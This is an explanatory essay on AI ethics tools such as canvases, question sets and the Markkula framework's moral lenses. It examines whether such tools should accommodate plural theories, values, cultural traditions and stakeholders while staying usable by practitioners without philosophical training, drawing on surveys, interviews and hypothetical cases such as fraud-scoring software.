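# Should AI ethics tools reflect plural values and work without philosophical training?

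## Where the demand for plural and accessible ethics tools came from

An AI ethics tool, such as a canvas, checklist, card deck, question set or assessment form, helps people identify and settle ethical questions about an AI system. Its users are practitioners, meaning anyone who designs, builds, buys or deploys AI, from a data scientist at a travel website to an official choosing software for a benefits office. The questions mostly concern stakeholders, the people and groups who can affect a system or be affected by it. Researchers who write about these tools often want them to be usable by practitioners with no background in philosophy and to allow for more than one view of right and wrong.

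A canvas is a large sheet of boxes that a team fills in together. Vidgen, Hindle and Randolph (2019), in *Exploring the ethical implications of business analytics with a business ethics canvas*, developed one at an online travel company, where staff covered it with sticky notes about benefits, rights, fairness and other topics. A question set serves a similar purpose in list form. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, gives to AI start-ups. One of its discussion questions, under the heading of doing good, is who or what might benefit from the company's product. Assessment forms are more procedural. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) includes the example of a privacy impact assessment that takes a company step by step through its handling of personal data. Card decks put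 one prompt on each card, for a team to draw and discuss. Other tools are scripts for meetings, such as the "consequence scanning" sessions of the British think tank Doteveryone, in which developers think through the direct and indirect effects of what they are building.

Catalogues of ethics tools often include software as well. For example, a developer can run a program called SHAP to estimate how much each fact about an applicant contributed to a loan refusal. People still have to debate whether the refusal was fair, and the canvases, cards and forms are meant to help them do that.

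People bring different normative theories to AI ethics. Normative claims are about what people should do, not what they actually do, and a normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Teaching materials for computing students often cover three families of theory, and a simple example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank has built a chatbot that advises customers who are in debt, and a trial has shown that customers follow the advice more often when they think the chatbot is a person. Should the chatbot introduce itself as a machine?

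Consequentialism is the view that results alone make an act right or wrong. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of good over harm for everyone affected. A consequentialist at the bank would weigh the debts paid off against the loss of trust if customers found out, and might well decide to keep quiet. Deontology is the view that people have duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would do some good. A deontologist would object that the customers have a right to the truth, and that the bank may not trick them even for the customers' own benefit. Virtue ethics starts from character. A virtue ethicist would consider what an honest and caring lender would do, and what sort of bank this one becomes if its staff get used to hiding things. That probably favours telling the customers, though compassion for people in debt, which is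 also a virtue, might favour keeping quiet.

### From principles to tools

The tools grew out of disappointment with lists of principles. In the roughly three years to mid-2019, companies, governments and academic bodies published more than 70 documents on the ethics of AI, which agreed to a surprising degree. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 such documents and found no principle common to all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Floridi and Cowls reduced the lists to five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability, which covers both explaining a system and answering for it. In May 2019 the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted similar principles together with six other governments. Three days later a state-backed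 academy in Beijing published a very similar set.

Morley and colleagues welcomed this agreement, though they thought it fragile, and turned to what it left undone. A developer who accepts that a system should be fair still has to pick a dataset and an acceptable error rate. The abundance of lists also created a problem that Floridi named ethics shopping, in which a company decides what it wants to do and then chooses the principles or framework that justify it.

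So in 2019 they looked for practical help. They drew a grid with the five principles down the side and seven stages of development along the top, from the first business case through data collection and testing to monitoring after launch, and tried to find something for each of its 35 boxes. Searches of academic databases and Google between February and July produced over 1,000 results. The team screened these for relevance, for whether a developer could act on them, and for use across industries, and reviewed 425 sources, some of them purely theoretical. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) later counted 106 tools and methods in the grid and checked which tools were still available.

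The tools were spread unevenly across the grid, which people in the field now call the Morley typology. The largest group was statistical methods for explaining a model's output during testing. Nearly all the tools for doing good were for the planning stage, and there were almost none for deployment, when a system goes into public use. Most of the tools the team found were of little practical use. The vast majority came with hardly any help on how to apply them, and where there was open-source code, the documentation was often thin and the code took a lot of skill to use.

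This judgement was based on documents, without observing developers using the tools, and the search left out tools made for a single industry or kept inside a company. So it is weak evidence of how good the tools were, but a fair picture of what a developer would have found in an afternoon of searching.

The skill in short supply was mostly technical. The 2019 complaint was about code libraries and missing instructions, and had little to do with philosophy. The idea that practitioners should not need philosophical training is older and reached AI ethics separately.

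### A classroom framework travels

The demand for plural and accessible ethics tools goes back to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in California. In 1996, *Thinking Ethically*, by Velasquez, Andre and colleagues, offered general readers a way to reason about moral issues in the news. The essay turned each of several philosophical approaches into one or two questions that anyone could ask about a decision. For the justice approach, the question was whether an action treats everyone the same way or shows favoritism. The essay spread well beyond the university. Brisbane Catholic Education, for example, uses it as background reading in *Moral issues*, a resource for Australian schoolteachers.

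The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics developed the essay's method into *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, last revised in 2021. Users gather facts, work through a set of moral questions, make a decision, and later review how it turned out. Computing teachers have adopted the framework. College of Charleston's *CSCI 392 Ethics Slides Feb 6 2023* (2023) include a "user-friendly step-by-step list" drawn from a ten-step version of it, and an exercise in which students take the roles of a consequentialist, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist to decide what moral code to write for a smart car.

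Schwarz brought the framework into computer forensics, the recovery and examination of evidence from computers, in *Teaching Ethics and Computer Forensics*, a paper in the proceedings of a 2005 conference on teaching information security. According to Vidgen and colleagues, Schwarz held that professional rules of conduct are essential but give too little guidance where the right course is uncertain. For example, an examiner searching a disk for evidence of fraud might come across a suspect's medical letters, and the rule to be thorough would then conflict with the rule to respect privacy. To make and defend a judgement in such a case, a person needs a framework that supplies arguments. Schwarz also warned against letting a "religious-philosophical" agenda drive ethical practice. The Markkula questions would have suited an instructor with those worries, since they supply moral reasons without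 requiring a class to adopt a school of thought.

A year later, *A Framework for Information Security Ethics Education* (Dark, Epstein and colleagues, 2006) proposed a similar scheme for colleges. In many American computing departments at the time, computer scientists taught the ethics course themselves, so they had a practical reason to want materials they could teach without a philosopher. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has since published *Introductory Modules* on data, software and cybersecurity, which it says require no training in ethical theory or philosophy from either students or instructors.

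At Harvard, by contrast, the computer science faculty asked the philosophy department for help, and philosophers write and teach short ethics modules within ordinary computing courses. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) justifies this approach on the grounds that understanding and defending arguments about what should be done is a skill that belongs to the discipline of ethics. Tools for working practitioners have mostly followed the Markkula approach.

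Vidgen, Hindle and Randolph extended that approach from the classroom to business. They worked in operational research, the mathematical analysis of how organisations run, and the related field of data science. They found that the ethical guidelines of the American and British professional societies described professional good practice and scientific values in general terms but offered little help to someone facing an actual problem. They also cited a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found no evidence that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, influenced decisions about software. "Following Schwarz", they listed four requirements for an ethical toolset for data science. It should go beyond general guidelines, require no "deep background in philosophy", reflect "the normative status of ethical reasoning",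 and be applicable to real decisions.

The words "Following Schwarz" don't make clear whether the list was Schwarz's own or Vidgen and colleagues drew it from the earlier argument. The Markkula material certainly came through Schwarz. The canvas has a box for each of the five sources of ethical standards that the framework had at the time (utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue), with short questions that the three adapted from Schwarz. Their question about justice, whether the outcomes treat everyone in the same way or "show favoritism and discrimination", is almost the same as the one in the 1996 essay.

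Their paper does not separately defend the requirement about philosophy. It lists the requirement as something readers will find obvious, and later authors have treated it that way. The requirement is also weaker than the Markkula Center's promise for its teaching modules, since a tool that needs no *deep* background in philosophy might still need some.

### How "normative status" became "normative diversity"

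In 2021 Morley and colleagues adopted all four requirements, crediting Schwarz and Vidgen, and added two. Tools should help developers think through possible futures, and stakeholders should take part in design decisions, not just be consulted. The team presented the six as the kind of help practitioners need if they are to be held to a duty of care, but acknowledged that the best way to provide it was unknown.

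Hladikova, Wang and Martinho took up the list four years later, when they built an online tool for software teams and tested it with people from the autonomous driving industry. They cite the same 2021 paper for it twice. In the introduction, they side with scholars who have called for tools that "reflect normative diversity". A few pages later, in a history of the field, they return to the older wording of the requirement.

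| Text | On philosophy | On the normative side | Items in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | no "deep background in philosophy" | "the normative status of ethical reasoning" | 4 |
| Morley and colleagues (2021) | the same | the same | 6 |
| Hladikova and colleagues, introduction | the same | "normative diversity" | 4 |
| Hladikova and colleagues, later section | the same | "the normative status of ethical reasoning" | 5 |

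The later of their two lists also drops thinking through possible futures and practical application to real decisions. It replaces them with a requirement that tools reflect the language and tensions of particular fields, which was the main concern of Hladikova and colleagues and is not in the 2021 list. The differences look like ordinary loose paraphrase, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to change the meaning of the third requirement.

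The meaning did change, though. Calling ethical reasoning normative means that ethics concerns what people ought to do and that an answer needs reasons. Facts alone cannot supply an answer. If the bank surveys its customers and 70 per cent would not mind an undeclared chatbot, it has learned something relevant, but not whether it may deceive the other 30 per cent. A lawyer's assurance that no statute forbids it would not settle the matter either. A tool that stopped at the survey or the legal advice would fail this requirement.

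Normative diversity means that there are several views of what people ought to do, and that a tool should have room for them. A tool can easily be normative without being diverse, or the reverse. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up benefits and harms for everyone affected and recommends the option with the highest total is normative, but it applies only one moral theory. A form with a space for each stakeholder's opinion can hold many moral views, but if no step requires anyone to weigh the reasons for them, the result is only a record of what people think.

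The slip may be understandable, because although the 2019 list did not mention diversity, Vidgen and colleagues met its four requirements with a framework of five moral approaches. Just before the list, they also cited Barocas and Boyd, who point out that data scientists who prefer different measures of fairness may simply hold different values, with no right answer between them. The Markkula tools had been plural for more than twenty years before anyone in this chain wrote plurality down as a requirement. Hladikova and colleagues describe ethics as a debate that welcomes disagreement and slowly builds up a "rich, and diverse normative foundation". On this view, a tool that is true to ethical reasoning would have to be diverse.

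Hladikova and colleagues were wrong about the list, but the 2021 paper also supports them nine pages later, where Morley and colleagues write that there is no "one" way to be ethical, even if practitioners might like there to be. In one of their examples, leaving race out of an algorithm's training data may reduce discrimination when the algorithm judges creditworthiness, but in medicine it may make the algorithm less accurate and so harm patients. In another, principles conflict because protecting public health means putting justice for a whole population ahead of individual choice. Since people in a democracy can reasonably disagree about which values belong in which algorithms, Morley and colleagues conclude that "we must allow for value pluralism". They think a framework should work like a guardrail that stops a team from crossing society's red lines. Within those lines, the team should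 discuss the matter openly and fairly until it reaches a decision acceptable to all, an ideal they take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Morley and colleagues are less clear about what they mean by pluralism. In philosophy, value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. In their 2019 review, they had explained the term as variation in values between groups of the population. Someone who believes in a single basic value could accept that people's values vary in this way. Their worry then was partly about power. Because the tools were still untested in real use and their effects were almost impossible to measure, they saw no guarantee that the tools did more than help the groups with "the loudest voices" build their own values into AI systems.

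Whichever kind of diversity is meant, it is hard to combine with accessibility. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics has dealt with both demands the longest and openly acknowledges the difficulty. Its framework now has six "lenses", each a set of plain questions representing one moral theory or value, and the Center warns that different lenses may lead to different answers. *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"* (Kwan, McLean and Raicu) explains that the lenses are brief because the framework has to be practical and accessible, and that it is not an "ethics algorithm". When considerations conflict, users have to balance them themselves.

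At the bank, that user is a product manager who has never read any moral philosophy. When the manager works through the questions about the chatbot, the answer to the one about good and harm is to keep quiet, but the answer to the one about rights is to tell the customers. An expert might have a worked-out view of when a right outweighs a benefit. Without one, and with a deadline to meet, the manager could simply choose whichever answer suits the launch. Can a tool that offers several moral views without ranking them give someone in that position usable guidance, and would the next team with the same problem get the same guidance?

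## Four meanings of normative diversity and the argument for each

Whether a tool with several moral views can guide anyone depends partly on whether "several moral views" means several moral theories, several values, several cultural traditions, or the views of several stakeholders. Suppose a benefits office wants to buy software that scores claims for fraud risk, so that investigators know which files to open first. A tool with several theories would have officials consider the purchase as a consequentialist might, then as a deontologist or virtue ethicist might. A tool with several values would have them consider privacy, fairness and efficiency separately. A tool with several traditions would have them check whether the software's definition of a household, or of a private matter, fits the lives of claimants from different backgrounds. A tool with several stakeholders would give claimants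 and investigators their own say.

The reasons for wanting these things differ, and so do the objections. A tool can also do well on one and badly on another.

### Several theories

One reason to include several moral theories is that people who use only one tend to overlook things. An official who judges fraud-detection software by adding up benefits and harms will ask how much fraud it catches and how many honest people lose a payment by mistake, but may never ask whether claimants knew that the office would use their data this way. A deontologist would start with that question. A virtue ethicist might be the first to notice that investigators who trust the software's scores stop reading the files. A team can only weigh the issues it has noticed, so it should do better if it uses several theories.

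Another reason is that nobody can be sure which theory is right. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and a purchasing team has no grounds for being more confident than they are. If the team relies on one theory and that theory is false, it may do something seriously wrong without any warning. If the team checks the plan against several theories and it is right according to all of them, the team can go ahead with more confidence, but if it is wrong according to one, the team has a reason to stop and think, even if no member fully believes that theory. Philosophers discuss this kind of reasoning under the name "moral uncertainty".

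A committed consequentialist would answer that consequentialism is true and, properly applied, leaves nothing out. A good calculation would already include claimants' anger at the secret use of their data and the mistakes of investigators who no longer read files. On this view, the other theories only add bad reasons to good ones. The argument from uncertainty also has no obvious stopping point. If a tool should cover theories that might be true, someone could ask for a lens on ethical egoism, the view that the right act is whatever is best for the person acting.

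The best reply is that an official with one free afternoon will not apply any theory properly, and people who calculate in a hurry tend to calculate in their own favour. Even a consequentialist could therefore use questions about rights as a reminder of consequences that are easy to forget. Uncertainty about which theory is right gives a theory only as much weight as it has credibility, and few people who have thought about egoism find it credible. But whoever chooses the lenses has to make that judgement, and users of the tool see only the lenses that were chosen. The reply also gives a team reason to consult several theories, but no reason to weigh them equally.

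### Several values

A tool can list several values and still rely on a single theory. For example, a consequentialist could hold that knowledge, friendship and pleasure are all good in themselves and that people should bring about as much of them as possible. So including several values needs its own argument, and the best-known one comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

Berlin was a value pluralist. He held that basic goods such as liberty and equality are each worth having for their own sake, and that when they conflict, no common scale can measure what people lose against what they gain. A familiar illustration compares the life of a nun with the life of a mother. Both can be good, but nobody can fully live both, and no calculation shows which is better. If Berlin is right, a person who chooses well in such a case still loses something. A tool that reduced everything to one score would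 hide that loss. The benefits office could not tell from an "ethics rating" of 7.4 that it had given up its claimants' privacy to gain accuracy.

The claim that there is no common scale is the most disputed part. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both supported it with an argument about small improvements. Suppose the officials compare one system that catches more fraud with another that needs less personal data, and after careful thought they judge neither to be better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the first system, such as catching one more false claim a year, should make it the better choice. The officials still don't think it is better, so the two systems were not equal. On a single scale, one thing is always better than another, worse, or equal. If none of these is true of the two systems, no single scale can measure them both.

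Value monists, who believe in one basic value, can reply that the officials may just be unsure. The systems could have exact positions on a common scale, too close together for anyone to tell them apart, and one extra false claim a year would not clear up the doubt. The political theorist Alan Brown objected to Berlin more broadly. He argued that people value freedom, equality and efficiency for their consequences, so everyone can compare them by what each contributes to the human good. The officials would then need to work out which system leaves people better off, and privacy and accuracy would both count towards the answer.

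A pluralist can reply that "the human good" itself seems to include quite different things, such as security, self-respect and the company of others, so the problem of comparing them comes back. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but tool designers may not need them to. A form with separate boxes for privacy and accuracy suits a pluralist, and a monist can use it too, since nobody knows how to measure the human good directly. If the form also adds the boxes into a total, it suits only someone who thinks that a common scale exists and that the designer has found it.

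### Several cultural traditions

The people who make a tool bring assumptions about what matters from the place where they live and work, and people elsewhere may not share them. If a government or a large customer then makes the tool compulsory, people have to live by the makers' morality without having had any part in choosing it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* compares the possible effect of badly made global AI rules with colonialism, in which a ruling power tried to force its culture and customs on the people it ruled. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* makes a similar point about AI models. Developers build their own culture's sense of which principles matter most into a model, and people then use it in another culture.

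*Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) describes an early case. In 1998, the researchers Turk and Trees reported on a conflict between Western designers of communication technology and the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples of Australia. The designers assumed that information should be open and equally available to all. Among these peoples, some knowledge belongs only to certain members of the community, and rules forbid speaking the names of the dead. A community archive that kept these rules would fail if a tool's checklist included the question "Can everyone access the information?"

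Several authors have tried to widen the range of traditions in AI ethics. The review *Whose responsibility?* reports that many scholars find African values missing or marginalised in supposedly universal frameworks. One of these values is Ubuntu, which emphasises humanity and connections between people. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE, has a chapter on classical ethics that covers Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto traditions alongside Western ones.

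Buddhism shows how deep such differences can go. Buddhist teaching describes the self as a changing collection of bodily and mental processes with no permanent owner. People suffer because they cling to an imagined self and to the things they want for it, and Buddhist practice aims to reduce this clinging. Much Western thinking about privacy starts from a separate individual who has a right to keep others out. From a Buddhist point of view, the wish to guard a private self can look like part of what causes suffering. Ess writes that for this reason some Asian societies have seen privacy as shameful. But Buddhists can still object to spying. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has argued that people who invade others' privacy act out of greed, ill will or delusion, which Buddhists try to overcome.

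A Buddhist approach can address other questions about AI. An article from United Nations University treats social bias as part of the unsatisfactory condition that Buddhism seeks to end. On this view, an algorithm is biased in the sense that matters if its results deepen racial or cultural divisions. A team taking a Buddhist approach might ask what suffering a product causes and whether it makes money by feeding cravings. None of the five moral approaches in the business ethics canvas would lead a team directly to the question about craving, though virtue ethics comes close.

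These examples might suggest that right and wrong simply vary from place to place. That is ethical relativism, the view that no moral standard holds beyond the person or culture that accepts it. Ess rejects it, partly because relativists tend to contradict themselves. They want everyone to tolerate other cultures, which is a universal norm, on the grounds that there are no universal norms. Relativism also leaves people with nothing to appeal to when cultures clash, so that force may decide. Ess is just as critical of what he calls ethical monism, the belief that one set of norms is right for everybody and that anyone who disagrees is wrong. (Value monism is a separate idea.)

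Ess defends a position between the two and borrows its structure from Aristotle. An apple is healthy because it helps to produce health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. "Healthy" has a different meaning in each case, but both meanings refer to health. In the same way, two cultures can share a norm and apply it differently. Norway, for example, had tighter rules than the United States about recording people in public, but in both countries the rules depended on what the people in the recording could expect. Germany and the United States protect privacy mainly as a right of individuals, while China and Thailand protect it mainly for families and groups. An earlier paper, *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics* (Ess, 2007), finds support for this pluralism in both Western and Asian traditions.

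*Glocalization of bioethics* recounts how the philosopher James Rachels used a similar idea against relativism. In his example, one people eats its dead and another is horrified by this, but both are trying to show respect for the dead.

This position is weakest when someone must decide whether a practice interprets a shared norm differently or breaks it. For example, a state might read every family's messages and say that this is how its culture understands privacy. Ess leaves such cases to *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom, which people acquire through long practice and whose application they will often disagree about. That is awkward for a tool meant to work for beginners. Ess also grants that this pluralism cannot by itself resolve cultural conflicts.

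Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, discusses people who exploit this weak point. To ignore an ethical demand, they can claim that the local culture does not value privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as a belief that the state should intervene. Some people therefore want human rights to serve as a common minimum. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes human rights as an "existing and flexible baseline" that most AI governance efforts have overlooked. A tool built this way could leave many questions to local traditions without treating tradition as a justification for abuses such as torture or secret detention.

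Wong takes this approach seriously but argues that it needs cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons. Its supporters have mostly overlooked cultural differences. Critics have long complained that human rights leave too little room for local values, and the later chapter *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* opens with the same complaint. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* adds that human dignity, a foundation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity and that its meaning varies between cultures. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, objects to replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration at all, and treats the idea as a shortcut that does not solve the problem.

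None of this is a good reason to give up the floor. The origin of an idea does not show that it is wrong, and people in many traditions have their own reasons to oppose torture. The floor would be most secure if each tradition could support it for its own reasons. It would also settle fairly little. A ban on torture does not help the benefits office make its decisions, and a human right to privacy does not by itself determine how much data about claimants is too much.

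Tools should also not assume that everyone in a country thinks alike. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined which guidelines Chinese academics cite when they write about AI ethics. Of the 110 works in the sample that cited any guidelines, more than half cited European ones and only 26 per cent cited those of the Chinese government. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, appeared in 37. A designer who gave Chinese users a "Chinese lens" without the European material would misjudge many of these academics.

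### What the guidelines agree on

If cultures mostly agree about right and wrong, tools may not need to draw on several traditions. The article from United Nations University argues that similarities are more common than differences, citing the large overlap among most AI ethics guidelines.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 AI ethics guidelines, justice or fairness in 68 and privacy in 47, though dignity in only 13 and solidarity in 6. The higher counts seem to show agreement, but some of it comes from how the researchers grouped values. They included consistency, diversity, equality, access and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", so a document about biased data and another about appeals would both count towards the 68.

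Jobin and colleagues knew this, and most of their paper is about the disagreements behind the shared words. The guidelines differ over what a principle means, why it matters, whom or what it applies to and how to put it into practice. For example, some name developers as responsible, while others name institutions or the whole industry. They also disagree about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

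Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, repeated the exercise with 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. One of these covers freedom, autonomy, democratic values and "technological sovereignty", which is a country's ability to supply its own technology. A person's freedom to refuse an automated decision and a government's freedom from foreign suppliers therefore count as the same principle. Definitions of a principle can also differ widely. In one document they cite, fairness means that AI brings social and economic opportunities to all. In another, from New Zealand, it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". Fraud software that never accused an honest claimant could meet the New Zealand definition without bringing anyone social or economic opportunities.

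Privacy varies in the same way. Corrêa and colleagues take an example from an earlier review. A 2018 Chinese white paper allowed AI to gather more information than people had agreed to give, while an Indian strategy paper called for the public to learn enough about data to consent properly. Both documents would still count as evidence of worldwide agreement on privacy.

Both collections also leave out much of the world. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from individual African or South American countries. *Worldwide AI ethics*, the larger collection, has 58 documents from the United States and one from Africa. The paper attributes this partly to the languages its researchers could read and to their search for documents labelled as guidelines, and notes that 17 African countries had data protection laws.

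The shared vocabulary is still useful because it gives people from different places a common starting point. It may fit the pluralism Ess describes, in which one norm has several interpretations. But counting words cannot show whether two documents contain different interpretations of one norm or different norms with the same name. If a tool contains only the word "fairness", each team has to supply its own meaning.

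### Several stakeholders

The case for including stakeholders comes from political philosophy. Suppose the fraud software flags a claimant who has moved house three times in a year. The claimant did not choose the software and cannot take the claim to another office. John Rawls held that power of this kind is legitimate only if those who use it can justify it with reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens. People in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, even when they think carefully and in good faith. So those in power must give reasons that people with different outlooks could share, which Rawls called public reasons, and not rely on reasons that make sense only to followers of one religion or moral theory.

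Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). When an office explains a decision, the person affected may reject the standards behind it. The claimant might doubt the statistics that link moving house to fraud, or accept them and still think it wrong to treat one person as a suspect because of what others did. Binns argues that the office must be able to defend both its evidence and its moral standards in terms that all reasonable people could accept. The same test applies to the claimant, whose objection would not be enough to block the system if no one else could reasonably be expected to share it.

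John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, gives a further reason to involve people. He proposes that AI ethics should value good procedures as well as good outcomes, and he sees taking part in decisions as an important part of human well-being. On this view, a consultation can have value even if it doesn't change the decision.

Neither argument is relativist. Public reason rules out some reasons, including any that deny other people's equal standing, and under it a plan is not right just because stakeholders want it. But its results depend heavily on who counts as "reasonable". Ess quotes a warning from the scholars Madsen and Strong that if we assume all reasonable people share certain understandings, "then we easily dehumanize those who in fact do not". A company could dismiss its critics as unreasonable and go ahead with its plan. Public reasons may also be too general to settle many disputes.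 Nearly everyone can accept that the office should prevent fraud and treat claimants fairly, but those reasons support opposite decisions here.

Defenders of public reason can admit that equal standing is a moral commitment, and that people who reject it will find the test unfair. They can also argue that even if an office cannot find reasons that settle everything, it can drop reasons that fail the test, such as "the supplier's model is confidential", which a flagged claimant could not be expected to accept. The argument is strongest for courts, benefits offices and others whose decisions people cannot escape, and weaker for a streaming service, whose customers can cancel.

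### How the public and practitioners rank values

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested how well practitioners could find acceptable reasons by consulting their own consciences. They surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the United States census on age, gender, race, region and income, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

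Survey respondents first picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12, each briefly explained. They then rated how important certain values were in particular settings, such as a clinic that predicts disease or a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Finally, they chose between conflicting values. The list came from published guidelines, but people in trial runs had not understood "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the team used "safety" and "social good" instead.

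In the census-matched group, 76 per cent put safety among their five choices, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed, though fewer chose accountability. Practitioners were more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity, and less likely to pick safety or performance. They also rated most of the values as less important than the public did, including fairness, which they favoured only relative to the other values on the list.

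When values conflicted, all three groups put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The sharpest disagreement was between fairness and performance, with the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaning towards fairness. Answers also depended on the setting, as people tended to favour performance in the clinic and on the streaming service, but fairness in banking and marketing. A tool with one fixed ranking of values would therefore have contradicted many of its users' judgements in at least one setting.

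The practitioners may not have been typical. Most answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Everyone was based in the United States. The survey is better evidence that practitioners cannot assume the public shares their priorities than of the exact size of the gap.

A common shortcut is to recruit a demographically mixed team and hope that moral diversity follows. The survey by Jakesch and colleagues gives this some support. Women and black respondents rated most of the values as more important than others did, and both groups were less common among the practitioners. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this demographic difference explains about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. The practitioners' greater interest in fairness had more to do with politics, since 52 per cent of them described themselves as liberal,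 compared with 26 per cent of the public. Respondents who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

People's backgrounds did little to predict their answers. Gender, ethnicity, age, education, politics and experience, together with the setting and the group, accounted for 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in how important people thought a value was, and 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in their answers about the conflicts. There are good reasons to hire a mixed team, including fairness to the people hired, but a team's mix of backgrounds may be a poor guide to how much its members disagree about moral questions.

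In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2026) followed up the survey with half-hour interviews of 11 people who design, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision). They expected the interviewees to weigh the same 12 values, but most rarely did. Some talked mainly about the law, the business and the customer's right to choose. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others concentrated on safeguards and human checks, and a third group appealed directly to right and wrong. Most interviewees kept to one of these approaches across all the scenarios.

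With 11 interviews, this is only weak evidence about practitioners in general, and the sorting was not clear-cut. The paper quotes an engineering manager to illustrate the focus on safeguards and later describes the same person as consistently focused on customers. Still, the finding raises a doubt about value surveys. People given a list of 12 values will rank them even if they don't think in those terms at work.

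### Two test cases

A team can easily achieve one kind of diversity without the others. In one case, five engineers with similar moral views examine the fraud software using a tool that has five lenses. In another, the benefits office holds a large public consultation and simply adds up the answers.

| What the tool should make room for | Five like-minded engineers, five lenses | Public consultation, answers added up |
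|---|---|---|
| Several theories | Yes, as questions to think about | Only if people give their reasons and someone reads them |
| Several values | Yes, if the answers stay separate | They shape the answers but disappear in the total |
| Several traditions | Not if every lens comes from the same one | Among those who respond, but the majority view prevails |
| Several stakeholders | No | People are heard, but those who lose get no reasons |

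The questions can help the engineers even though they think alike, because a question about rights can make someone think of a problem that would not otherwise have come up, whatever that person's own opinions. But the interviews by Roberts and Zarrin suggest a limit. An engineer who sees ethics as a matter of law and customer choice may answer the question about rights by checking the contract, and then answer the one about character in much the same way. If all five engineers do this, the team will fill in all five boxes from the same point of view. They probably won't notice, because members of like-minded groups tend to overestimate how many other people agree with them.

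The consultation reaches far more people but can still fail them. Suppose 1,000 residents respond, and 600 approve of counting frequent house moves as a sign of fraud. Most of the 400 who object are seasonal workers, who move for their jobs and would be flagged every year. The office could report 60 per cent support. But the seasonal workers most need a justification, and "most people were in favour" is a weak one, because the majority will never bear the burden. If the office had asked for reasons, it might have learned about the seasonal work and dropped the indicator.

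*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project with a similar difficulty. Thirty community organisations spent two years helping to train an AI model to draw more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of images 37,710 times, and the team used majority voting to turn their judgements into training data. People preferred the new model's images to the old model's more often than the reverse. But many comparisons ended in a neutral answer, and a majority vote cannot show whether that was because the image did not show enough to judge, because it was good in one way and bad in another, or because the participants disagreed.

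### Differences that a list of values leaves out

Most work on pluralism in AI is about representing people's different values. Mushkani argues that designers can exclude views earlier, when they choose a system's ontology, its assumptions about what exists and what counts as evidence. A street can be a traffic route, a place of memory or somewhere to sleep. If a designer treats it as a photograph to be scored for "inclusivity", people can dispute the score but not what a street is. Mushkani calls this ontological flattening. It can happen even when the system draws on many people's values, because the designer chooses the categories before consulting them.

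Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, illustrate the point with pictures of trees. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a picture of a tree, then told it that the user was from Iran, then asked in Persian. The pictures stayed much the same, each showing a lone trunk with a tidy crown of branches and no visible roots. Haghighi and colleagues were more interested in the missing roots than in the trees not looking Iranian, which someone checking for bias might object to. A botanist may think of a tree as part of a network of roots and fungi, and some Indigenous traditions treat it as a giver of gifts, but neither idea fits a picture of an isolated object.

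The same criticism applies to paper tools. A typical canvas has a box for stakeholders, meaning people and groups. Ess describes the culture of the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples as above all about the land, a set of places joined by traditional meanings. A member of these communities could write an opinion about the land in the box. But the form treats the land as something that stakeholders have opinions about, and the person may reject that assumption. Adding another lens or inviting more people would not remove the assumption.

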